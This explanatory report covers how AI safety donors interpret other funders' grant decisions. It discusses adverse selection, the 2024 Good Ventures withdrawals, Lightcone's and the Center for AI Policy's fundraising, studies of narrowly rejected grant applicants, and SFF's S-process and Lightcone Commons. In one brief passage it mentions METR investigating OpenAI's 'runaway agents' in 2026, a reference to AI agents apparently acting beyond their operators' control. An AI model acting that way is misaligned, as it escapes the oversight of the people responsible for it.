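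Stein-Perlman thought donors gain much more from finding excellent projects than from sorting borderline ones. Moving $1 million to a project ten times as good as a donor's minimum standard gains the equivalent of $9 million, while stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the standard saves the equivalent of $500,000. In some areas, he wrote, nobody is paying attention and great opportunities go unfunded. A donor in one of those areas has less reason to worry about adverse selection, since few informed funders have had a chance to reject the projects there. Stein-Perlman noted that many of his points came from reasoning rather than experience.

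### When a bad grant does harm

A weak project may only waste the donor's money. Some projects can also do damage, for example by giving policymakers a bad impression of the whole field, and the number of funders able to launch those projects matters.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of people who all want to serve the common good and can each start something that affects everyone. If they all act on their own judgment, it will happen more often than it should, because the most optimistic person is enough to start it. The version published in 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases.

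To see when this matters for donors, suppose that five funders like the one in the example each examine all 100 organizations independently, and that one grant is enough to launch an organization. On average, nearly all of the 20 strong organizations and 33 of the weak ones will get started. With one funder, 12 strong and 8 weak ones would. If a strong organization does $10 million of good after its costs, the totals are:

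| Loss from each weak organization | Total with one funder | Total with five funders |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a wasted grant) | $112 million | $165 million |
| $10 million (a wasted grant and some harm) | $40 million | −$130 million |

The five funders do better than one as long as funding a weak organization costs less than about $3 million. But even when the only loss is money, the fifth funder wastes slightly more than it adds, because almost every strong organization already has a backer by then.

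*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general case for conformity, noting that even the paper that makes this case concedes the historical record doesn't support it. The argument for holding back therefore fits projects with an identifiable way of doing harm better than it fits new organizations in general. A donor who likes a group that writes free software can treat other funders' refusals only as evidence of the group's quality. If the group plans to publish details of how to misuse AI, the donor should find out whether the other funders were unimpressed or were trying to prevent publication.

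Austin Chen, who publishes Manifund's *The Fox Says*, told Zhang that he didn't think Manifund should devote significant resources to addressing adverse selection. He compared its grants to early investments in start-ups, where one huge success can make up for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that a start-up investor can lose only the investment, while a safety funder might do harm beyond the money lost, for instance by funding outreach by someone combative and unconvincing.

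Chen replied that it depends on the numbers. If one of 100 projects is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about nothing, funding them all gives +600. A careful funder who picked ten and avoided all four harmful ones would need more than a 60% chance of including the best project to beat that on average. But if two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything gives −1,000, and careful screening is worthwhile.

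He believed the first case was closer to reality and that the best projects often look unimpressive early on. His example was his own project, Manifold, which he said looked sketchy when ACX Grants funded it. Two other programs turned it down. This is one success that he chose himself, and neither he nor Kaufman had a count of harmful projects.

Still, Zhang's list made Chen somewhat more inclined to check with other funders. He estimated that Manifund had done so for 2 of its roughly 20 grants. He thought it was worth doing only for grants above about $50,000, since every check delays the applicant's money and interrupts someone else's work. The totals that the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) gave for 2022 imply an average grant of about $40,000, so many grants to new projects would go ahead without a check under Chen's rule.

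### A donor who hesitated

In *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, Abraham Rowe (2023) argued that organizations in the effective altruism community would be safer with a few dozen donors who each gave $1,000 to $25,000 than with one very large donor. Neel Nanda, who works on technical AI safety, objected that an organization doesn't really have a diverse set of donors if the smaller ones defer to the large one.

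Nanda said he earned enough to be one of these donors, but would hesitate to fund an organization that he knew Open Philanthropy had passed up or dropped, unless he understood why and felt comfortable disagreeing. He feared funding something harmful, and he expected Open Philanthropy to have spent more time on the question than he had. He saw weaknesses in this reasoning, because grantmakers are short of time and information and probably miss many good projects. He would worry less, but still a bit, about funding such an organization in technical AI safety, his own field.

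His expertise should make a large difference. Suppose the funder in the example has examined and refused an organization, leaving a 10% chance that it is strong. If a donor whose judgment is right 70% of the time likes the organization, that chance rises to 21%, and if the donor is right 90% of the time, it rises to 50%. But a researcher's expertise covers only part of what a funder may have examined. Ryan Greenblatt, who said he was in a similar position to Nanda, thought professional grantmakers were usually better placed to judge a project's possible harms, compare it with other grants, and know whether private information made it look suspicious.

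Peter Wildeford replied that Open Philanthropy couldn't evaluate everything and seemed to prefer organizations with a track record, so other donors could help new organizations build one. Greenblatt thought this was mainly a reason for more people to work as grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. Nanda agreed that smaller donors should fund promising people who had no track record yet. Open Philanthropy has often made no decision about these people that smaller donors could defer to.

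ElliotJDavies suspected that many medium-sized donors could together allocate money efficiently, as investors do in a market. Nanda answered that nobody can bet against a charity, so nothing corrects for donors who overrate one. Davies pointed out that donors can move their money elsewhere, much as investors sell shares. Nanda accepted that many donors might be wiser than a few, but thought large funders were more like hedge funds, and small donors more like people who trade in their spare time.

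A commenter called Larks suggested that Open Philanthropy could publicize what it doesn't evaluate, so that other donors wouldn't mistake its silence for a refusal. Another, David Manheim, had found that when funders have heard of a donor, most will privately tell that donor whether they turned someone down, and often why. At the least, they will say whether they oppose a project or just aren't interested. A wealthy newcomer they haven't heard of might not be told as much.

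### Whose decision was it?

A donor who knows that Open Philanthropy declined a grant may still not know who made the decision. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser (2024) tried to correct what he saw as growing misconceptions about its AI grants. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities, very often because it wasn't the right funder or had other priorities that quarter. The fact that it had declined someone "says nothing about why", he wrote, and most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

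A donor can still infer something from a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Suppose half of all applications are outside the funder's field, and the funder rejects those without judging their quality. A refused organization then has a 16% chance of being strong, instead of 10%. If four in five applications are outside the field, the chance is 18%. So if Muehlhauser's description is right, an unexplained refusal should make other donors only slightly more doubtful about an organization.

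Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, thought people should stop saying "OP is funding X" because the phrase didn't distinguish the judgment of Open Philanthropy's staff from Good Ventures' willingness to pay. He said Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation in the past, so if Open Philanthropy didn't recommend a grant, people could roughly assume that most of its staff didn't consider that grant more cost-effective than the ones it did recommend. He argued that by 2024 the relationship had changed so much that people could no longer assume this.

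Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase and said his team was changing its own usage, but he denied that the old inference had ever been sound. He wrote that even the AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote. Habryka answered that until late 2023 staff had told him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them considered substantially better than average. Both accounts could be true if staff often disagreed about borderline grants but rarely about outstanding ones. Neither Muehlhauser nor Habryka offered records that would settle the question.

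They also disagreed about how much Good Ventures' preferences mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so a founder mainly needed to know what Good Ventures would accept. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own AI governance and policy team. Habryka then offered to bet that the share was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but conceded that he knew much less about Muehlhauser's area.

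Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center AI policy groups to several funders. The commenter Jason noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures among them. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He thought this should hardly affect founders, because millions of dollars were available from other donors and his team had found few opportunities that met its standard. Habryka didn't believe a shortage of good projects was the real obstacle.

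In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka said a project then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts describe the podcast as pretty one-sided.

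Other donors have good reason to care who is right. In the example, an organization that the staff examined and rejected has a 10% chance of being strong. An organization that the staff approved but the donor declined to fund has a 60% chance, the same as one that received a grant. Neither of these unfunded organizations appears on a public list of grants. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists and passed on projects that suited them better than Good Ventures. Those philanthropists could hear what the staff thought of an organization, which a donor couldn't learn from the list of grants alone.

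### When a funder stops paying

Nanda took it more seriously when a funder ended its existing support. He wrote that, knowing nothing else, he would have a fairly strong reason to stop funding an organization if Open Philanthropy stopped. It would suggest that Open Philanthropy had made the effort to evaluate the organization and decided not to renew the grant, even though renewing was the easiest option.

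*Most donors get risk wrong* supports his assumption that renewing is easiest. It argues that donors seldom monitor their grants well, don't like admitting mistakes and don't want to let down a nonprofit they favour, so failing projects keep their funding. If that is true of a funder, its renewals mean little, but a decision to stop is unusual and worth noticing.

In the example, 12 of the 20 organizations that received a first grant are strong. Suppose the funder reviews them all after two years and drops 5% of the strong ones and half of the weak ones. A dropped organization then has a 13% chance of being strong, down from 60% when it received the grant.

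But a funder may also stop because it is leaving a field, and then the chance that the organization is strong stays at 60%. If a fifth of the grantees work in a field that the funder abandons, and it reviews the rest as before, a dropped organization has a 38% chance of being strong. Funders have left fields in AI safety or closely related work. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had helped direct other donors' money to some organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, which it would have been very unlikely to do if its staff had lost confidence in them. A donor can sometimes tell why a funder stopped by checking what happened to similar organizations. If the funder dropped all of them in the same year, it probably left the field. If it dropped one and renewed the others, it is more likely to have found a problem with that organization.

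## What happens to organizations that a leading funder declines

An organization without the lead funder's money can look for another large funder, collect small donations from many people, or earn income. It can also shrink or change its plans, and if nothing works, it closes. The AI safety organizations with the best-documented histories mostly tried several of these options at once.

They had also lost the money in different ways, which a list of grants doesn't show.

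| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| Declined: the organization asked and the funder said no | Open Philanthropy and the Center for AI Policy, by 2025 |
| Dropped: the funder had given before and decided to stop | Good Ventures and Lightcone, 2024 |
| Not funded recently: earlier grants, but none lately | Open Philanthropy and the Center for AI Safety, late 2024 |
| Did not apply | Lightcone and the LTFF |
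| Never funded, and perhaps never applied | Open Philanthropy and Manifund |

Lightcone never asked the LTFF for money because its head, Oliver Habryka, also helped to run the LTFF, so the missing grant was not a bad sign. A member of Manifund's team guessed that Open Philanthropy had first found Manifund too hard to assess and later too risky for its own reputation, but he called this speculation.

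### The Good Ventures withdrawals of 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", small areas within the fields it supports. *An update from Good Ventures* put them at less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field. Open Philanthropy had directed more than $750 million in 2023, so 5% would have been around $40 million a year across all causes.

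Good Ventures also stopped expanding into new causes by default. It said fast growth had overextended its leaders, who wanted to pursue fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had time for. It said it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

The announcement didn't list the areas Good Ventures would stop funding. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy gave only one example, research on AI systems' moral interests. A commenter who knew the animal welfare field added wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates. Habryka reported that Good Ventures would also stop funding "rationality community building", meaning support for the community around the online forum LessWrong. Much of the affected work was therefore unrelated to AI safety.

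People disagreed about the reasons. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna didn't consider the work valuable and wanted to avoid projects that looked strange or could hurt their reputation. Moskovitz at first said this was basically right, then took it back because readers had understood him to mean only public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than money. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust other people's choices by default, and he didn't want to discover he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He also said he believed all of the work was valuable in expectation, though he had less conviction about some of it.

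They also disagreed about the size of the change. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a good part of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed the part was "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a matter of judgment. The 5% figure doesn't settle this, because it measures dollars, and an area that receives little money can contain some of a funder's best grants.

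A third disagreement was about what Open Philanthropy would do for the organizations that lost out. An anonymous commenter had heard that staff were told they were no longer doing this work, not that they needed to find another funder for it. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was already inviting other funders to come forward and would do much more to find them. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* later reported surprising early success in working with other funders, but across all its causes, not just the ones it had abandoned.

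Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support from Good Ventures, which it had relied on for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. A staff member estimated that the group had also missed out on significant money for research on AI sentience, but called the estimate speculative. In AI safety, a person who evaluated applications for SFF in late 2024 guessed that groups outside Good Ventures' remit had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants.

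In October 2025 Good Ventures lifted some of its funding restrictions. Berger said it would now consider research on AI sentience, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas. He didn't think this changed much, because Open Philanthropy was by then finding other donors for such projects. But an organization that was ineligible in 2024 and still existed a year or so later might be eligible again.

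### Lightcone becomes smaller

Lightcone runs LessWrong, where much AI safety research first appears, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Its three big funders had been the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka's November 2024 appeal for donations. The Future Fund disappeared when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt in 2022. Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees.

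Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure in two stages. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone.

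Lightcone had already cut its spending before Good Ventures' 2024 decision. Habryka wrote that it fell from $8 million a year to $3 million around 2023, when the FTX money was gone but Open Philanthropy was still paying for LessWrong. Good Ventures was therefore not responsible for the whole fall. Its decision did threaten the smaller organization, because Open Philanthropy's last two grants had averaged about $1.5 million a year, half of what Lightcone now planned to spend, and Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank.

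Habryka said that most of the staff who worked on AI safety considered LessWrong well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, wrote publicly that LessWrong had been strongly positive for his team's goals and would probably remain so for some time.

SFF continued to give but couldn't fill the gap. About half of its evaluators usually had to abstain from judging Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. Jaan Tallinn had also helped pay Lightcone's settlement with FTX's creditors and treated part of that money as an advance on later gifts. Until Lightcone had worked off this $1.29 million advance, it would receive only half of what SFF's evaluators recommended.

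Individuals and paying guests made up much of the difference. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both became rich through cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each. Lighthaven took in about $1.8 million in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025. The venue cost $3.6 million to run in 2025, so it needed only about $400,000 in donations that year. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects needed another $1.7 million, and a mortgage payment deferred from 2024 took $1 million. Donors gave almost exactly the $3.1 million total.

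Some of the venue's income may have come indirectly from Coefficient, the lead funder. MATS, a long-standing Coefficient grantee, paid Lightcone about $1.2 million in rent in 2025, more than a third of the venue's income. MATS was planning to move to its own premises, so Lightcone had to look for other customers.

Habryka said that Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026 and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations, just above the lower figure. That total may not include gifts made by other routes. An organization that relies on such gifts has to persuade its donors again every year. One donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again because he felt lukewarm about most of Lightcone's projects.

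Lightcone could also ask LessWrong's readers for donations. About 3 million people visit the site each year, and some of them know exactly what they would lose if it closed. Few organizations could do the same, and a new research group that needs $1 million has no readers to ask.

### Two new projects that Open Philanthropy turned down

Habryka is the only source for two cases in which Open Philanthropy declined to support a project at an early stage. His team built software and procedures for SFF, and later started Lightspeed Grants, a program through which donors besides Tallinn could fund promising projects. He says Open Philanthropy refused to fund either and that its staff discouraged him from working on them, mostly in casual conversations.

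SFF had Tallinn's support, and it grew. By late 2024, SFF and two other programs had used the team's software to distribute more than $100 million over five years. By 2026, Moskovitz was funding almost half of SFF's main round, although his advisers had once declined to support its development.

Lightspeed Grants ran one round. It didn't need Open Philanthropy's money for the grants, but it needed someone to pay for developing and running the program. Lightcone stopped working on it, in large part because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. By the end of 2025, Lightcone was pursuing the idea in a different form, sponsoring another pool of money for AI safety, the ARM Fund, and planning tools to help many donors coordinate their grants.

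SFF's success doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy made a mistake. Neel Nanda argued at the time that it was natural for Tallinn to pay, since this produced a truly independent donor, and Habryka agreed that the decision wasn't crazy. A lead funder loses nothing by declining a good project if another wealthy donor will cover its costs. The refusal did more harm to Lightspeed, which had no such donor.

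### When one large donor replaces another

The Center for AI Safety organized a 2023 statement in which many leading researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Open Philanthropy named the center among its grantees in its review of that year. By late 2024, according to the SFF evaluator quoted above, the center was receiving no money from Open Philanthropy. SFF gave $1.1 million to the center and $1.6 million to its political arm, together about 14% of SFF's $19 million round.

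The center may have applied and been turned down, or it may never have applied. The same evaluator wrote that METR hadn't received money from Open Philanthropy recently either, but had enough for the short term. METR was still operating in the summer of 2026, when it sent researchers to investigate OpenAI's runaway agents. A gap in a funder's grants can mean that an organization is in trouble or that it has found other funding.

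SFF had limited capacity to replace a bigger funder. It had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and exceeded its plan, but still named organizations that it would have given more to with another $5 million or $10 million. The evaluator thought both parts of the Center for AI Safety could have used more money.

Rethink Priorities found a replacement funder for part of its work. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, promised to support the group's insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. McCaleb had also been one of Lightcone's two biggest individual donors in 2023. Several organizations can come to depend on the same few replacement donors, and if one of those donors stops giving, all the organizations he supports lose funding.

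A fundraiser by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, shows how much hundreds of smaller donors can give, although it isn't a case of a funder declining an organization. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million before matching, an average of about $5,000 each. More than half of them were new. SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds, but MIRI was still well short of its $6 million target, and its staff expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January a single donor offered $2.9 million, which was more than all the other gifts combined, excluding the match.

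Even an organization with hundreds of supporters may depend on one or two very large ones. If an organization needs $3 million a year and its typical donor gives $5,000, it has to find 600 donors, then persuade most of them to give again the next year. MIRI has been known in this field for many years, and 62% of the money its donors gave came from people who had given before. A group in its first year has no previous donors to ask.

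### The Center for AI Policy closes

The Center for AI Policy tried to persuade the US Congress to pass AI safety laws. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* (2026) dates its founding to 2023 and its active work to June 2023 through May 2025. It operated for about two years, so it must have had some early funding. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that he had been unable to get funding from traditional donors and that the center would close unless it raised more money within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates.

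Green-Lowe asked the public for help, as Habryka had done. A commenter discussing the appeal counted eight funders and individual donors that had declined, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the LTFF. One reason given to the center was that a funder "had heard from third parties" that it wasn't a valuable opportunity. The commenter thought this could be a good reason if the third parties were trustworthy and well informed, and wanted to hear why the center believed they were wrong. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the reason was good because they didn't know who the third parties were.

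The center didn't survive. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (September 2025) attributes this partly to hiring mistakes and other internal problems, and partly to funders favoring research and setting what it considers an unreasonably high bar for advocacy. Longterm Wiki mentions only the lack of money. The fuller account is more believable because it includes the center's own faults, although it too comes from people who wanted more money to go to advocacy.

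Lightcone and the center both asked the public for donations after large funders had declined to fund them or withdrawn support. Several differences could explain why only Lightcone is still open. It sold something people would pay for, and many potential donors used its website every day, whereas few donors saw the center's meetings with congressional aides. Lightcone also kept SFF's support, and Open Philanthropy's staff continued to praise it publicly.

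The center was also unlucky in its timing. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. *Closing the LTFF* says that few funders made grants in AI safety in 2017, and that other grantmakers have since set up large programs for technical research, policy and career changes. A similar group that ran out of money in late 2026 would have more funders to ask, though few of the biggest take general applications.

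### Scientists who just missed a grant

These histories can't show how much harm a refusal does by itself, because organizations that funders refuse differ from those they support. Two studies of scientists come closer to isolating that effect by comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one, much as Howell did with technology companies.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, studied a Dutch grant program for recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research money as those who narrowly missed one.

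The study found no evidence that the winners did better in later competitions because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Winning itself seemed to help them, which fits a certification effect. But some of the gap arose because the losers applied for other grants less often after missing one.

Winners of a first grant can be more likely to get a second one just because more of them apply again. Suppose 60% of winners and 40% of losers reapply, and evaluators approve 20% of the applications from each group. Then 12% of winners and 8% of losers get a second grant, which makes winners 50% more likely to have one even though evaluators treated both groups the same. In AI safety, lists of grants don't show whether a founder gave up after Coefficient said no or was refused by every other funder too.

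In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found a more encouraging pattern among nearly 1,200 junior scientists whose applications for a major US National Institutes of Health research grant fell just above or just below the funding cutoff. A narrow miss made applicants more likely to leave, and predicted a more than 10% chance that they would disappear permanently from the agency's system.

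In the first five years, 16.1% of papers by those who stayed were among the 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% of papers by the narrow winners.

The narrow losers' advantage could arise simply because the weakest of them left, which would raise the group's average even if nobody improved. To test this, the researchers removed the weakest winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people. The narrow losers still did better, so the setback seems to have made at least some of them better scientists, though the study doesn't establish how.

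The studies don't show that rejection is good for founders. A junior scientist who misses one grant usually still has a university post, a salary and colleagues, while a founder may have only a plan. The studies were also of people who nearly won, so they provide no evidence about clear rejections. An AI safety founder who is rejected without further detail often can't tell how close the decision was.

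### The organizations that never started

The Dutch and American researchers had a list of everyone who applied. Nobody outside the funders has such a list for AI safety, so recovery looks more common than it is. Lightcone and the Center for AI Policy both existed long enough to publish an appeal, but a founder who is refused $200,000 and takes a job at a technology company leaves no website, staff or closure announcement.

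Suppose a lead funder refuses 60 new projects. Forty never begin. The other 20 start with money from elsewhere, and two years later 8 have closed and 12 are still running, so 20% of the original 60 survived. Someone who counts only the projects that started would get 12 of 20, or 60%. If six of the eight closed projects can no longer be found online, that person would find only 14 projects and get 12 of 14, or 86%.

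This is survivorship bias. It is worst for first grants, because new projects are the easiest to abandon. It matters less for the 2024 withdrawals, because the affected organizations already had staff and a public record, so people would have noticed if they had disappeared.

Organizations write long public appeals when they are desperate, but one that replaces a lost grant has no reason to tell anyone. The easiest cases to find therefore leave out the groups that hardly suffered, as well as the founders who gave up at once.

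Some projects that never start are no loss. Some of the 40 founders in the example would have run weak organizations, and some may have done more good in another job. To find out, a funder would have to ask the people it refused what they did next.

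## Ways to learn from a first grant without copying it

Donors can treat a first grant from Coefficient Giving as one piece of evidence and add their own judgment. AI safety funders have tried several ways of doing this, from software that combines the views of evaluators who disagree to asking another funder why it said no. Some of these arrangements have directed a lot of money, but nobody seems to have checked whether their grants turned out better than an ordinary foundation's.

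### The S-process

SFF's S-process is for a funder who wants several opinions on the same applicants and doesn't want to wait until everyone agrees. The S stands for "simulation", because the funder can use the software to see where the money would go under different choices. A round works like this:

1. People with small budgets make quick early grants, which SFF calls speculation grants. These also act as a filter. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
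2. The funder chooses the evaluators, or "recommenders". The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives six as the usual number.
3. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest and study the applications. For each organization, they state how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall.
4. They discuss their differences and revise their figures if someone persuades them.
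5. The funder does the same for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to give money on each one's advice.
6. The software takes turns between the recommenders, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains. On each turn, a recommender's next portion of money goes to whichever organization that person values most, given what it has already received.
7. The funder looks at the result and makes the final decision.

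For example, a funder might have $400,000 and trust two recommenders, Maya and Tom, equally. They score the first, second and third $100,000 for each of three organizations out of 10:

| Organization | Maya's scores | Tom's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing group | 10, 9, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4.5, 1.5 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 3 | 4.5, 4, 1.5 |
| Training program | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 |

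Maya's first $100,000 goes to the testing group and Tom's goes to the policy group. They make the same choices on their second turns, so each group gets $200,000. The training program, which both of them like fairly well, gets nothing. If the funder had averaged their scores instead, the training program would have received $300,000, the testing group $100,000 and the policy group nothing.

With another $200,000, Maya would give $100,000 to the training program. Tom would then choose the program too, because he scores a second $100,000 for it at 6 and a third $100,000 for the policy group at 3. They would therefore share the cost of the organization they agree on. If the funder trusted Maya more and gave her $300,000 of the original $400,000, the testing group would get $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each.

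The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process intentionally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Tom can back the policy group even though Maya wouldn't, and the funder hears both opinions. In an information cascade, by contrast, later donors see only earlier donors' decisions. The drawback is that if Maya thinks the policy group is dangerous, she can't block the grant herself and has to persuade Tom or the funder.

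The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 projects and the amount each track recommended for them. Thirty-three projects received money from only one track, and nine from all three. This suggests that the recommenders disagreed a good deal, although a track may have given nothing because another had already met the need. MIRI got $1,561,000 from the Freedom track and only $46,000 from the Main track, but its president, Nate Soares, was one of the six Main recommenders and couldn't recommend money for his own organization.

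SFF also created a simulated recommender from the average of everyone's scores, which accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. Other donors can use these figures to see whether a project had a few enthusiasts or broad, moderate support, which they couldn't tell from the total alone.

The 2025 figures also show that recommenders didn't simply approve the early grants. Seven projects had already received speculation grants that exceeded the recommenders' later recommendations by a total of $590,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for instance, had received $235,000, but the recommendation was $85,000. However, applicants that no speculation grantor liked usually didn't reach the recommenders.

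### Nine minutes per application

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, has been an SFF recommender four times. After his first round, in 2021, he noted that most of the money had gone to organizations openly connected with effective altruism, and expected people who distrusted that movement to object. Separate scores don't prevent correlated errors if the funder chooses recommenders who think alike.

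By 2026, SFF had added a preliminary evaluation stage and better tools, including AI tools, but the core process was the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that more than 200 applications passed the preliminary stage. Recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. He always spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. The rules also required him to return to every application repeatedly, with little benefit. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load, though he still viewed it positively overall.

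A recommender with nine minutes may well look at who else has funded an applicant and defer to them, which would defeat the purpose of asking several people. Mowshowitz prefers to solve this by letting evaluators concentrate on subjects they know, which saves time but means fewer people judge each organization.

### Lightcone Commons

Mowshowitz was describing Lightcone Commons, a new platform where he is a paid evaluator. Oliver Habryka launched it in July 2026 to open the S-process to many funders, with a round every three months. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field and recommend organizations that never applied. Applicants don't need a speculation grant first. The platform has imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a founder doesn't have to find each funder separately.

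It also tries to solve the "giver's dilemma", in which each donor waits for someone else to pay. According to Lightcone Commons, for-profit investors want to be first, but nonprofit funders want to be last so they can spend their money on things only they care about. On the platform, funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the first pays about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000.

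Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform, with discounts for large amounts. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. Choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about 10 hours, and judging organizations directly takes about 50.

Several funders can follow the same evaluator, so an organization might have five backers on the platform and still have impressed only one person. Later donors should ask who recommended a grant as well as who paid for it. Evaluators also earn more when funders give more on their advice. At the standard rate, an evaluator whose recommendations moved $5 million would earn $100,000. This gives evaluators a good reason to investigate carefully, but also a reason to recommend what funders already like.

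The evaluators may not be very independent of each other either. Of the seven Habryka named for the first round, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky help lead MIRI, and Habryka and Caleb Parikh have both helped run the LTFF. Habryka personally selects evaluators unless a funder brings one. His staff also rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and a commenter asked whether those ratings would influence funding decisions. By default, evaluators can see each other's rankings. The platform could hide the star ratings and other evaluators' rankings from each evaluator until they had submitted a first ranking, though the ratings would then save less time.

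The funders overlap with those of other institutions too. These were the tentative commitments in July:

| Funder | First round ($M) |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| Two anonymous donors | at least 5 |
| LTFF | about 2 |
| ARM Fund | about 2 |
| Two individuals | about 0.3 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz would provide about 62% of this money. Tallinn is also SFF's main funder, and most of the money Coefficient directs comes from Moskovitz's fortune. Parikh ran the LTFF, which has since closed, and also runs the ARM Fund. Tallinn's $10 million depended on the others giving at least $10 million. Excluding Moskovitz, they had pledged about $9.3 million, so if he had withdrawn, the platform could have lost Tallinn's money too, unless the anonymous donors gave more than their minimum.

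These shared donors limit the platform's financial independence more than its independence of judgment. Moskovitz can restrict what his own money pays for, but he can't stop Tallinn from funding an organization that Good Ventures wouldn't support. Moskovitz is also participating even though Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone in 2024. But a founder with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may still rely on only two donors. A commenter on the launch pointed out that this could distort matching grants, because Coefficient's money could trigger a match on the platform and Moskovitz could be paying for both.

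Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants by mid-November. In its bulletin that month, Manifund expected the platform to give $45 million in 2026, while Habryka had planned to give $15–25 million in the first round. The second round wasn't due to finish until January 2027, so the first was probably much larger than planned. The platform can clearly attract money, but it will take years to learn whether its evaluators noticed good organizations that Coefficient had missed.

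### When a small donor goes first

A large funder can miss a small project because investigating it takes staff away from bigger grants. The SFF evaluator who compared funding bars in 2024 suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors". They would support individuals, urgent projects and new organizations that needed less than $250,000, then introduce the promising ones to Open Philanthropy, which would learn from the smaller donors' first grants and could help the recipients grow.

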